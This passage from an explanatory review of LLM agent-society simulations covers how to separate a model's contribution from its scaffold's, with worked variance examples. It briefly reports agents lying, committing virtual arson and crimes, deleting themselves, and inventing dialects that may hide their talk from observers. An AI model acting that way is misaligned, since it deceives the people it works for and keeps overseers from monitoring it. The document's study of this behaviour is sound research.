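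In their list of limitations, Akkil and colleagues withdraw much of the claim about attribution. They describe the results as illustrations of what the platform can reveal, not as causal claims about the models. They add that all towns had the same ten agents, roles and running time, and that tool calls and vote counts are imperfect measures of crime and governance. They also chose relatively cheap models, which they say may behave differently from each supplier's best.

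Press coverage has mostly left out these reservations. In *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, Angelo (2026) reported the totals for *Fortune* under a headline that called Claude the safest, without mentioning the tools' descriptions or Claude's lies. The OECD's incident monitor also has an entry on the study, *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026). A language model generated the entry's text, so it is not an independent expert judgement.

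Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports the researchers' explanation that the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. That explanation can't be right for Grok, whose agents were punching each other within hours of the start. Five of the ten had broken the rules by the end of the first day.

### GovSim and a second Emergence World

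Testing many models in one scaffold predates Emergence World. In 2024, *Cooperate or Collapse*, by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, introduced GovSim, which ran many models through the same agent architecture in a game about a shared resource. The models are now out of date, but such a game has an advantage over a town. The resource either lasts or runs out, so the main result does not depend on whether somebody classes a threat as a crime. The narrower setting also gives the agents fewer unrelated ways to fail.

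But GovSim also tests models in only one architecture, so a model that exhausts the resource might be greedy, or it might be bad at using that architecture's memory or at working out how much it can safely take.

In September 2026, Emergence AI published a larger experiment, Emergence World 2, with eight towns of ten agents each. Seven of the towns each used a single developer's models, and the eighth used a mix. 24tv.ua's *Чат-боти створили власну мову й приховують свої розмови від спостерігачів* lists the model families as Claude, Gemini, Grok, OpenAI's models, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. The models were stronger than those in the first experiment and, according to Newsbeast's *Όταν οι αλγόριθμοι συνωμοτούν*, included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The study had not been peer reviewed when Exame's *Agentes de IA passam a se comunicar em 'língua própria'* (2026) covered it in late September.

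Agents in several towns developed dialects, which attracted more attention than any other result. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения*, written by a reporter who read the full study, gives the share of unintelligible messages as 40 per cent for Gemini, 35 per cent for OpenAI and 30 per cent for Claude. 24tv.ua, which relied on Euronews, reports 55, 50 and more than 40 per cent for the same models, about 20 per cent for DeepSeek, and understandable language for Qwen and Mistral. Both accounts rank the first three models in the same order, but their figures for the same model differ by more than most of the models differ from each other.

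Language models, rather than people checking each message, judged whether a technically trained observer could recover the general meaning, according to The Insider. The comparison therefore also depends on the judging models, which may interpret some dialects more easily than others. Tony Thorne, a linguist at King's College London, compared the agents' messages to James Joyce's prose and to professional jargon, which only insiders understand.

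Accounts of the agents' motives also differ. In a remark to *Science* quoted by Exame, Nitta said there was clear evidence of the agents trying to be less transparent than the researchers had expected. But the study includes a caveat, reported by The Insider, that shared jargon alone does not show an intention to hide anything.

The scaffold probably contributed to the dialects, although nobody asked the agents to invent them. Agents with long-term memory can store a new phrase, see it again in later prompts and pass it on. Some of the vocabulary also comes from the setting. Mistral's agents repeated "ledger remembers who" almost 5,000 times, meaning that the shared record preserves past actions, and DeepSeek's agents used "forge-smith" for a program that makes tools for the others. They would have had less reason to use either phrase in a town without shared records or tool-making.

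*GlossoGen* (2026) also supports an explanation that involves both the model and its surroundings. Its agents handled a simulated emergency in which each had only part of the information and a limited communication budget. They developed new, non-English languages when the models were capable enough and the conditions included both the tight budget and a chance to review the task afterwards. Some models that were too weak to create such a language could still learn an existing one. In a town populated only by those models, they would have appeared to have no tendency to speak in code.

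## Can the model's share and the scaffold's share be measured?

Emergence World varied the model under one scaffold, and Project Sid varied the scaffold under one model. A crossed design varies both, by running every model under every scaffold. Researchers can then write the outcome of each run as a sum:

$$y_{msr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_s + \gamma_{ms} + \varepsilon_{msr}$$

Here *y* is the outcome of run *r* with model *m* under scaffold *s*, for example the number of thefts.

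- μ is the average over the whole experiment.
- α is the model effect, the distance between that average and the model's own average across all the scaffolds.
- β is the scaffold effect, calculated in the same way across all the models.
- γ is the interaction effect. It is what remains of a pairing's average after subtracting μ and the two effects above.
- ε is run noise, the difference between one run and the average of all runs with the same pairing.

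*MedicalHarness* (2026) uses this decomposition for benchmark scores on medical tasks. The arithmetic doesn't depend on the subject, so it works equally well for a town experiment.

### An invented example

Suppose researchers count harmful acts per run for two models, each tested in a town and in a coding scaffold, over enough runs for the noise to average out.

| | Town | Coding scaffold | Average |
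|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 4 | 22 |
| Model B | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Average | 21 | 3.5 | 12.25 |

Model A's average is 9.75 above the overall average, and the town's is 8.75 above it. If the two effects were additive, A would commit 12.25 + 9.75 + 8.75 = 30.75 harmful acts in the town. It commits 40, and the difference of 9.25 is the interaction effect. The same numbers with different signs give the other three cells. For example, B in the coding scaffold is 12.25 − 9.75 − 8.75 + 9.25 = 3.

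The variance of the four cells is the sum of the three squared effects:

$$9.75^2 + 8.75^2 + 9.25^2 \approx 95.1 + 76.6 + 85.6 = 257.2$$

The model accounts for about 37 per cent of the variance, the scaffold for 30 per cent and the interaction between them for 33 per cent.

These percentages describe differences between cells. They do not mean that A's training caused 37 per cent of the 40 acts and the town caused another 30 per cent, because most of the acts disappear if either the model or the scaffold changes. A commits only 4 in the coding scaffold, and B commits only 2 in the town.

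The interaction also belongs to neither the model nor the scaffold. *MedicalHarness* includes it in its "harness share", which would be 63 per cent here. Someone who studies models could just as reasonably include it in the model's share, which would then be 70 per cent. The two shares would total 133 per cent because both count the interaction.

The shares also depend on the measurement scale. If the researchers care about ratios and analyse the logarithms of the counts, the model's share rises to about a half and the scaffold's falls to about a sixth.

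### The share depends on what is in the sample

Now suppose the researchers replace the coding scaffold with a near copy of the town, perhaps the same software with a different map. Model A scores 40 in one town and 36 in the other, and B scores 2 in both. The model effect is now 18, and the scaffold and interaction effects are 1 each. The model's share is therefore over 99 per cent, even though neither model has changed.

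The scaffold's share depends just as much on which models are compared. If the researchers go back to the coding scaffold but replace B with a model that is closely related to A and scores 38 in the town and 5 in the coding scaffold, the scaffold's share is over 99 per cent.

The model's share depends on which models and scaffolds are compared. Heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that goes with genetic differences, depends on the population in the same way. Height is more heritable among children who all eat well than among children some of whom are starving, although the genes work the same way in both groups.

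Real estimates of the scaffold's effect vary accordingly. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found that the choice among three coding scaffolds explained 0.3 per cent of the variance in whether a task was solved. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing the scaffold moved one model's success rate by 27 points. Hardy and colleagues repeated their leaderboard analysis, leaving out one combination of benchmark and scaffold at a time, and the scaffold effect was among the components that changed most in relative terms.

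A scaffold can also have a large effect while explaining little of the variance. Suppose agents steal at 10 per cent of opportunities under one scaffold and at 20 per cent under another. The second scaffold doubles the rate of theft, but the choice of scaffold explains only about 2 per cent of the variance, because most of the variation is between one opportunity and the next. The 0.5 per cent that Gringras reports for scaffolds also comes from yes-or-no outcomes, so it does not by itself show that scaffolds have little effect. In the same analysis, the model explained only 1.5 per cent. The interaction between scaffold and benchmark was about three times as large as the scaffold's own effect, so a scaffold's average effect was a poor guide to its effect on any particular test.

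A developer with two candidate models and two products can still use the decomposition, because those four pairings are the only ones that developer needs to compare. A claim about scaffolds in general would need a representative sample, and nobody has a list of scaffolds to draw it from.

### One persona in three formats

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) come closer to a crossed design for social behaviour by testing four models with the same small changes to the text that agents read. One of their two settings was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect in each of ten rounds. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

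Both players were copies of the same model and had the same persona, a strategic participant who wants to maximise long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. Ye and colleagues wrote this persona as prose, as a bulleted list and as a table, and ran each version 30 times per model. With GPT-5.2, cooperation was 98.2 per cent with the prose and 23.0 per cent with the bullets. The results table gives the change in cooperation relative to prose, in percentage points.

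| Model | Bulleted list | Table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

The paper's summary compares the models by their largest change, 75.2 points for GPT-5.2 and 7.7 for DeepSeek, but those figures come from different changes of format. For the switch from prose to bullets, the change was 75.2 points for GPT-5.2 and 1.3 for DeepSeek.

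In these figures, about 59 per cent of the variation in average cooperation that the three formats produced was common to the four models. The other 41 per cent depended on the combination of model and format. This calculation leaves out the models' overall levels of cooperation and does not correct for noise between runs, which slightly inflates the 41 per cent.

The three versions are not quite equivalent. The prose ends with "while staying competitive", whereas the list makes this a separate instruction, "Stay strategic and competitive". But the table contains the same instruction and hardly affected GPT-5.2, so the wording cannot be the whole explanation. The software may also have contributed, because it recorded a defection whenever it could not interpret a model's answer after one retry. A format that made answers harder to interpret would therefore have appeared to make the model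 less cooperative.

Other changes had smaller effects. Describing the same game in terms of fairness or risk changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by up to 19.3 points, and the other models' by 3 to 9. Ye and colleagues also varied the agents' memory, presenting earlier rounds as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics. The largest difference was 6.2 points for GPT-5.2, which was statistically significant, and 2.7 for Claude and 1.0 for DeepSeek, which were not. Gemini's was 13.8 points but not significant, so its runs must have varied a good deal, and thirty were too few to show whether the format of its memory matters.

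Some rewordings have little effect. In *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), a study of a simulated market, one agent inferred what a shopper was willing to pay. Paraphrasing the system prompt (the standing instructions) usually changed the estimates by no more than about 5 dollars, but they varied by up to 95 dollars across different descriptions of the shopper.

### From one agent to a group

Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four simple programs: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that chooses at random and one that copies its opponent's last move. Switching GPT-5.2's persona from prose to bullets changed cooperation by an average of 27.1 points against these programs, compared with 75.2 against a copy of itself. Playing a copy also increased the effect for Claude (from 31.5 to 77.7) and Gemini (from 7.0 to 35.7), but reduced it for DeepSeek (from 10.1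 to 1.3).

An effect might grow between copies because both players read the new format and each reacts to the other's defections. But the result also depends on the format. Switching GPT-5.2 from prose to the table changed its cooperation by 58.9 points against the programs but by only 1.2 against a copy. So a designer who tests a persona format on single agents could miss a problem that appears only in a group, or worry about one that disappears there.

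However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of interaction, because the prompts also differed. The prompt described a program as an opponent following an unknown fixed policy, and a copy as another model-driven player with the same prompt framing. The second description might lead a model to cooperate more before the other player has done anything.

The second setting was a simulated social network in which 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation could post, repost, reply or stay silent for 15 rounds. Ye and colleagues measured *stance assortativity*, which is 0 if agents interact without regard to opinion and 1 if they interact only with those who share theirs. Writing the personas as prose instead of bullets lowered it by 0.194 for GPT-5.2 and by 0.035 for Gemini, but did not change it significantly for Claude or DeepSeek V4 Flash. In paired runs, GPT-5.2's agents chose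 the same type of action 99.7 per cent of the time, but with prose personas they directed more of their reposts and replies at agents with other opinions. Here too the versions differed in more than layout, because the bullets gave each agent's opinion as a number from −2 to 2 and the prose gave it in words.

The effect of memory length also depended on the model. When Ye and colleagues extended memory from two rounds to four, assortativity rose by 0.063 to 0.092 for the other three models but did not change significantly for GPT-5.2. Testing only GPT-5.2 would have made this part of the scaffold look unimportant.

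### An audit card for simulations

Ye and colleagues propose a *Social Simulation Audit Card*, a five-step procedure for checking how far a conclusion depends on such choices:

1. State the claim and how widely it is meant to apply.
2. List the design choices that could affect it, and decide which of them correspond to something in the situation that the simulation represents.
3. Before looking at results, choose which alternatives to test and how much change the claim can tolerate.
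4. Report the size and uncertainty of each effect.
5. Classify the claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation or inconclusive.

The second step is to decide how to interpret a change. If news of Isabella's party spreads only when the characters have many acquaintances, that is a finding about parties, and the claim should state this condition. But if the news spreads only when the personas are written as bulleted lists, the claim depends on a software detail that has no counterpart in a real village.

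Applied to GPT-5.2, the card classifies the claim of stable cooperation as sensitive to implementation. It classifies the claim that an echo chamber formed as inconclusive, because Ye and colleagues had not specified how much assortativity counts as an echo chamber. This shows that the third step is hard to do afterwards.

They caution against assuming that their results hold beyond the two settings, selected changes, four model families and fixed numbers of rounds they tested. Neither setting is a town. The agents have no homes, daily plans or reflections, and they choose from two actions in one setting and four in the other. Most of the changes are much smaller than replacing one scaffold with another. The experiment makes it plausible that a town's results are fragile too, but a town might also be more stable, since one line of a persona is a small part of what is in the prompt.

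### Three models with and without feelings

*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of removing whole modules, using several models. It examines whether agents reproduce a pattern the sociologist Fei Xiaotong described in rural China, in which obligations are strongest towards close family and weaken with social distance. Eighteen agents, twelve of them in two families, divided up work and shared the products for 30 rounds. One module rated how other agents' actions felt, a second judged their conduct morally, and a third recorded how close each agent felt to every other on a scale from 1 to 5.

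The models were DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, all now old. With the full scaffold, all three produced a stable division of labour, few work proposals between the two families, and lasting differences in whose proposals others followed. With GPT-4o-mini, agents who felt close to their community also kept matching its needs after a bad round better than other agents did, but with the other two models this advantage was absent or reversed.

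Ji and colleagues then removed all three modules, leaving the agents with only beliefs, desires and intentions. The table gives results for the full and reduced scaffolds.

| Pattern | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini-2.5-flash-lite |
|---|---|---|
| Division-of-labour score | 0.971 → 0.979 | 0.833 → 0.833 |
| Proposals between families | 6.9% → 0.7% | 10.3% → 1.3% |
| Average influence over others' work | 0.186 → 0.056 | 0.382 → 0.234 |
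| Link between closeness, family and influence | not significant → undefined | not significant → undefined |

(The paper prints the same figures for GPT-4o-mini as for DeepSeek in the first three rows, down to the last digit. Two models are very unlikely to agree so exactly, so this is probably a copying error, and the comparison really rests on two models.)

The division of labour survived, and Ji and colleagues call it "largely LLM-native". But removing a module leaves the environment in place as well as the model, and here the environment may explain the result. The software raises an agent's skill at whatever it works on, and the paper's justification of the score describes it as the match between an agent's work and its skills. An agent with equal skills who always splits its time equally would get a perfect score without specialising at all. (The formula in the appendix compares skills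 with preferences instead, which has a similar weakness.)

Cooperation between families nearly vanished without the modules, and influence over others fell by 70 per cent with DeepSeek and 39 per cent with Gemini. These are real changes in behaviour, but the link in the last row could not be calculated for the reduced scaffold, which keeps no record of closeness. The family pattern was also partly built in. Ji and colleagues set the initial closeness between agents, and the conditions they defined in advance include a "kinship protection floor", which presumably stops relatives from growing too distant.

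The modules seem to depend on each other, so the contribution of one cannot be measured by removing it alone. Without the moral module, the link between feelings and closeness was no longer significant for DeepSeek or Gemini, and for GPT-4o-mini it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative. These results contradict the paper's claim that the modules work independently because the link remains intact without the moral module.

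### Why a town counts as one observation

Some regressions in this study use 540 observations (18 agents times 30 rounds). These provide far less evidence than 540 separate experiments would, because agents in one run respond to each other, as in Emergence World's chains of retaliation. The experimenter also assigns a model and a scaffold to a whole town, so a comparison between towns has only as many independent observations as there are runs.

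A standard formula shows how much the agents' dependence matters. If each run has *k* agents, and ρ is the correlation between agents in the same run, researchers should divide the number of agents by

$$1 + (k-1)\rho$$

to find the number of independent observations they are worth. In an invented experiment with ten towns of ten agents and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the hundred agents are worth about eighteen independent ones.

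Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested whether interaction changes copies of one model. Eight copies received briefings about a budget and then talked in pairs for 30 rounds. Their answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire shifted by about 0.9 points more than those of copies that received the same briefings but did not talk. The effect was small, given a possible range of 0 to 20, but nearly identical in two scenarios.

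Conversation may not be the main cause. Copies that wrote private notes for the same number of calls shifted by about 0.7 points more than the silent ones, and the remaining difference between talking and writing alone could be chance. The correlations within runs were also low. The largest divisor in the main experiment, 1.91, came from a condition in which the agents never interacted, while the divisors for agents that did talk were 1.00 and 1.24. Zheng and colleagues are right to treat the run as the unit, but their questionnaire data are a weaker reason for doing so than the way experimenters assign conditions. Correlations are probably higher for outcomes such as theft.

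### The cost of a crossed town

A modest crossed experiment might run each pairing of four models and three scaffolds ten times, for a total of 120 runs. Each pairing needs repeated runs because interaction can't be distinguished from noise with only one. Interaction is also the hardest effect to estimate precisely. In a two-by-two design with equal noise in every pairing, estimating how much the gap between two models changes from one scaffold to the other takes four times as many runs as estimating the average gap with the same precision.

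No price has been published for such an experiment, but it can be estimated roughly. Zheng and colleagues report about 90 hours on an H200, a data-centre graphics processor, for 56 runs with a mid-sized open model. Forty of those runs involved conversation, at about 960 model calls each, so a conversational run took at most 2.25 hours. Gemini's town in Emergence World involved about 12,900 actions, judging by its crime count and crime rate, and each action needed at least one call. At the same speed, one such town would take about 30 processor-hours and 120 of them about 3,600, which is well within a company's budget. The real figure could be several times higher, because town prompts are long and the strongest commercial models cost more to run. In some scaffolds, the work also grows much faster than the population. Ji and colleagues' scaffold has every agent assess every other, so doubling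 the population from 18 to 36 would raise the number of assessments per round from 306 to 1,260.

Preparing the scaffolds may be harder than paying for the runs. Each model has to work properly in each scaffold, or the experiment will measure failed tool calls instead of social behaviour. The outcome also has to mean the same thing in every scaffold. The invented example used a single count of "harmful acts" for a town and a coding scaffold, but setting fire to a simulated library and deleting a colleague's files have no common unit. Researchers could avoid much of this by testing the models in variants of a single town, such as with and without a punching tool, a long memory or a reward for influence. The model's share would then apply only to that family of towns.

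## Does social behaviour appear with almost no scaffold?

Researchers can also remove most of the scaffold. If agents still develop a social behaviour without reflections, plans or personas, those components cannot be its only source. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) reduced the scaffold to a short prompt and the task to picking the same letter as another agent.

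### The naming game

Twenty-four agents, all copies of one model, choose names from a shared list of ten letters. At each step, the software draws two agents at random, and each picks a name without seeing the other's choice. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50. Each agent's prompt contains the rules, the results of its last five interactions and its score over those interactions. The prompt does not mention the population. It describes a 100-round game between Player 1 and Player 2, although the software keeps changing the partner.

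With all four models, the group settled on a single name, although nothing rewarded the group as a whole for agreeing. Groups running Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so by the fifteenth population-wide round, while those running the older Llama 2 took longer. All four models are now dated. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups with 26 names to choose from.

Copying the last partner is not enough to explain this agreement. In a version with only two names, Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents kept their name 99.4 per cent of the time after a match and switched 97.3 per cent of the time after a mismatch. If agents followed that rule strictly and remembered only one interaction, the group would never agree. When a Q-player meets an M-player, each switches to the other's name, so the number of agents using each name stays the same.

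A second remembered interaction can break the stalemate between Q and M. When an agent had failed twice, first playing Q against M and then M against Q, copying its last partner would have meant playing Q, but Llama 3.1 did so only 45 per cent of the time. When the same failures came in the opposite order, it copied its last partner and played M 85 per cent of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely two-step histories, it chose M 56.3 per cent of the time, compared with a statistically neutral 50.8 per cent with no history. Agents that play M then match their partners more often, which leads more agents to play it.

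Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a *collective bias*, because agents with an empty memory show no preference while groups of them favour one name. They also found it in a version of Llama 3.1 without instruction tuning, so that stage of training is not required, at least here. The term "collective" slightly overstates the group's role, since an evaluator could put the same two-step history into a single agent's prompt and see the same preference. But an evaluator who tested the model only with an empty memory would miss the bias.

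Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added committed agents that always used the other one, and looked for the smallest share that could make everyone else switch. Comparable experiments with people had found a threshold of about 25 per cent. The models' thresholds ranged from 2 per cent for Llama 3 to 67 per cent for Llama 2, and also depended on which name was established. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents.

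The groups behind that range differed in size and memory as well as in model. The Llama 3 groups had 48 agents with a memory of three interactions, while the others had 24 agents with a memory of five. Two per cent of 48 is about one agent, and that agent had less memory to overwrite in each of the other 47.

### Recall or interaction?

The naming game is a well-known experiment, and the models' training text presumably includes descriptions of it. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, gave a model the game's prompt and asked it to identify the game, what to do after a success and how the game would converge. The model identified a coordination game, recommended repeating the successful choice and predicted rapid convergence on one action. They conclude that the published results cannot be distinguished from memorisation of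 the training text.

They also object that agents keep only the last matched word in their vocabulary, which makes further matches almost automatic. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli defend this rule as a standard part of the game. But their original paper describes agents whose memory still includes earlier failures after a match. The rule seems to belong to the older mathematical model of the game, while the 99.4 per cent came from the language model's own output.

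Their answer on memorisation is stronger. They asked several models, five times each, whether the prompt described a game against one player or a whole population, and the answer was always one player. Advice to stick with the first success makes sense in a game against one player, but it would hinder agreement across a population because different pairs would settle on different names. Memorisation also makes it hard to explain why some groups gave up an established name under pressure from a minority, or without any such pressure. The winning name also varied from run to run, and the names that won most often differed between models.

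Given the reply, the models were probably not reciting the group's outcome. The reply is much weaker evidence that the individual agents' strategy was new, since a model could easily have learned from game theory texts to repeat a successful choice. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that models given a payoff and a short memory can use what they already know to form a shared convention, but weak evidence that they can invent coordination.

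Knowledge from the training text is part of the model's contribution, so behaviour that relies on memorisation would still come from the model rather than the scaffold. Memorisation would, however, limit what the result predicts, because a model that coordinates when it recognises a famous game may not coordinate in a product where nothing resembles that game.

One way to detect a memorised script is to change the payoffs so that following it loses points. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) did this with twelve open-weight models in several classic games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, but the altered version gave the responder 40 points for rejecting. Only R1-Distill, the one model trained for reasoning,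 consistently rejected offers below 40 and accepted the rest. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, even though rejecting them would have earned it more. Its behaviour matches the threshold of about a third that researchers usually report for people.

The same model showed another possible sign of memorisation in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma that Bin Tareaf had altered so that cooperation always paid more. It cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32 per cent of final rounds, much as players often defect in the last round of the ordinary game. These results make the worry about memorisation credible for such games. Flint Ashery and colleagues had avoided the ultimatum game because, when they informally questioned models about it, most cited the existing literature as the basis for their choices.

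### The same game with twelve models

Bin Tareaf also ran a naming game with 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five interactions. Conventions formed with ten of the twelve models, but six of them reached one after 50 interactions, the earliest the software could detect it. In the five cases with saved records, the agents had matched in each of the first twenty interactions, always on the first letter in the list.

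Bin Tareaf first took this as evidence that the models were retrieving an answer without negotiating. But every agent had received the letters in the same order, and the software replaced unreadable answers with the first letter. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each agent and removed that default, the same five models needed between 75 and 129 interactions. They still settled on the same letter as before, so they shared a preference for the letter itself, and the common order had made agreement faster. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start, but when they offered the whole alphabet, their groups still always chose A, which individual agents already preferred.

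One line of persona text could also determine whether a convention formed at all. The small Llama 3.1 model in the benchmark never formed one with a plain persona and always did with a self-interested one. So neither failure nor success under a minimal scaffold is enough to judge the model.

Conventions were the benchmark's most robust result. In a game where players contribute to a shared pot, eight of eleven models matched people's typical first-round contributions, but none matched their typical last-round contributions. People usually contribute less as the game goes on, but only one model did. The models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the benchmark is poor evidence about today's leading systems.

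Agreeing on a letter is also an easy convention to form. People who repeatedly describe the same things to each other develop short, stable descriptions. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) cites an earlier study in which pairs of AI systems developed no such conventions and became less accurate over the rounds. Judging by its full title, the paper's own result is more favourable, since both LLMs and people learned to form conventions, though "just not with each other".

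### Fifty agents with nothing in particular to do

Agents playing a letter game cannot form friendships. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) kept more of the scaffold but gave their fifty agents no goals, assigned roles or daily plans. Each agent had a fixed persona and a memory in which it could write its own notes. The agents could post on a public feed, send private messages or join group workspaces. The software prompted any agent that had received a notification or been inactive for 30 minutes.

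Alisch and colleagues ran this world ten times from the same starting point with Qwen3.5-122B, for about 70 hours each time. In every run, the agents first contacted many others and then narrowed their attention to a few. On average, about 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs were *sustained*, meaning they were in contact for at least seven hours in a row.

Some pairs formed again and again. Sociable agents would often pair up by chance, so the researchers calculated how much repetition to expect if each agent kept its number of partners but the partners were chosen at random. They repeated the experiment with another model, Llama 4 Scout.

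| Pairs sustained in at least | Qwen3.5, observed | Qwen3.5, expected | Llama 4 Scout, observed | Llama 4 Scout, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 runs | 56 | 53.3 | 11 | 21.4 |
| 4 of 10 runs | 23 | 12.2 | 0 | 1.9 |

With Qwen3.5, nearly twice as many pairs as expected recurred in four or more runs. This regularity is real but small, since 544 different pairs were sustained in at least one run. Agents running on Llama 4 Scout also formed selective pairs, but none recurred in four or more runs. Alisch and colleagues estimate only about a 2 per cent chance of finding no such pairs if the effect were as strong as with Qwen3.5.

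How selective the agents were also depended on the model. Agents on Qwen3.5 kept up contact with 3.2 others on average, compared with 23 for GLM-4.5-Air and 39 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, each in a single run. But reading somebody's post counts as contact, so agents that regularly check the public feed will appear to have many relationships. The scaffold mattered too. Qwen3.5 agents formed larger cliques and more sustained pairs when the researchers left them with only the public feed, or when they were given personas from one survey-based collection.

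A further test swapped the stored memories and conversation histories of two agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, but kept their personas the same. Without the swap, Leonard's regular partner Mary sent him 574 messages over the next day. With it, she sent him none and sent 30 to Jacquelynn, who now had Leonard's memories. This was only one swap in one 24-hour continuation, but the same model ran every agent, so a difference between models cannot explain why Mary switched to messaging Jacquelynn.

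### What a minimal set-up leaves in place

The free-form world and the naming game remove different parts of the Smallville scaffold.

| | Smallville | Free-form world | Naming game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Written for each character | Drawn from an existing collection | None |
| Goal | Intentions for some characters | None | Maximise one's own points |
| Memory | Everything, retrieved by score | Notes the agent chooses to write, plus conversation history | Last five interactions |
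| Reflection and plans | Scheduled | Not scheduled | None |
| When the model runs | At each time step | After a notification or 30 idle minutes | When the software draws the agent |
| Possible actions | Anything the software can turn into movement or talk | Posting, messaging, reading, taking notes | Picking one name |

Even the setup in the last column has a scaffold, because someone still has to write the prompt, decide when to run the model, sample an output and treat it as an action. The payoff is a rule of the environment, but the model receives it as a sentence in the prompt.

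The naming-game prompt contains several such choices. It asks which value Player 1 should pick, so the model is strictly advising a player, and the software treats the advice as a move. It calls the exchange a "partnership game", though agents sometimes accepted a loss to hurt the other player's score. It also asks the model to think step by step. In Bin Tareaf's Prisoner's Dilemma, adding a similar instruction lowered one model's cooperation rate by 99 percentage points.

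Removing these choices would not produce a neutral setting. Setting memory to zero is still a choice of memory length, and agents without memory could agree reliably only if they already preferred the same letter. A prompt without a stated goal leaves the model to infer one. A town's results can therefore be checked only against measurements under smaller scaffolds, because a model's social behaviour cannot be measured without any scaffold. Prompt format can matter under smaller scaffolds too, as Ye and colleagues found with their bulleted personas.

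A small scaffold has the advantage that researchers can vary nearly all of it. Flint Ashery and colleagues rewrote their prompt in two other styles and replaced the letters with random strings, and the groups still reached a biased consensus. Each variation that still produces the result makes it more reasonable to attribute that result to the model, at least within that kind of game.

These experiments show that agents can form a convention without reflections, plans or personas, and can settle into regular pairs without goals or a daily schedule. Those components may still have an effect when they are present. The ten agents that stopped smoking in the cafe, for example, had norm modules. Even if they would also have stopped with only a short memory, the modules might still have produced the rule in the original run, or made it spread sooner and last longer.

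## Do results from a town carry over to deployed assistants and coding agents?

A model in a product usually has far more software around it than the agents in the naming game had. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven coding harnesses as of July 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The harnesses ranged from about 100 lines of code to about a million. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, did the same for thirteen open-source coding agents. Together, these studies allow a fairly detailed comparison with a town.

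### What happens inside a coding agent

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix how a website displays dates. The scaffold builds a prompt from its standing instructions, a description of the available tools, any notes it finds in the project folder, and the request. The model responds with a tool call, perhaps a search for the word "date". The scaffold checks whether the call is allowed and, if so, runs it and adds the output to the next prompt. The model then opens a file, edits it and runs the tests, one call at a time, until it submits its work or reaches a limit on steps or cost.

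Seven of Rombaut's thirteen agents mainly use this loop of reasoning and acting, which researchers call ReAct. Most of them add to it, for example by trying again when the tests fail. Some agents work quite differently. Agentless follows a fixed sequence of steps, and Moatless Tools searches a branching tree of possible fixes. Aider gives the model no tools to call and relies on the user to find the right files.

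In Smallville, every question the model answered came from the code, including whether one agent, John, should react to seeing another, Eddy. In a typical coding agent, the model's last tool call largely determines what it reads next, and no standard prompt suggests starting a conversation.

| | Smallville | Coding agent | Simple chat assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drives the loop | The game clock and fixed code | Mostly the model, through its tool calls | The user, one message at a time |
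| What is in the prompt | Character summary, current scene, retrieved memories | Instructions, project notes, the task, tool results so far | Instructions and the conversation so far |
| How old context gets shorter | Retrieval picks the highest-scoring memories | Summaries, truncation and other methods; some small agents keep everything | Summaries or truncation in long conversations |
| What persists between sessions | The whole memory stream | Files, transcripts and, in some products, memories | Nothing, or saved notes about the user |
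| Persona | A paragraph about one character's life | A short professional role, if any | A general helper |
| Goals | Written intentions and daily plans | The user's task | The user's request |
| Tools | None by name; code turns text into movement | From none to more than 40 | None, or a few such as web search |
| Who else is present | 24 copies of the same model | The user and, in some products, sub-agents | The user |
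| What stops a run | The researchers' time limit | Submission of the work, or a limit on steps or cost | The end of each reply |

Towns also differ in how closely they resemble deployed systems. Emergence World's scaffold, with its tool calls, searchable memories and diaries, was more like a coding agent's than Smallville's was.

Chat assistants are becoming more like agents. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Meta that more than ten million people in the United States and Canada set up its Muse assistant within six weeks of launch. Many of them connected it to their e-mail and calendars.

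### Products with memories

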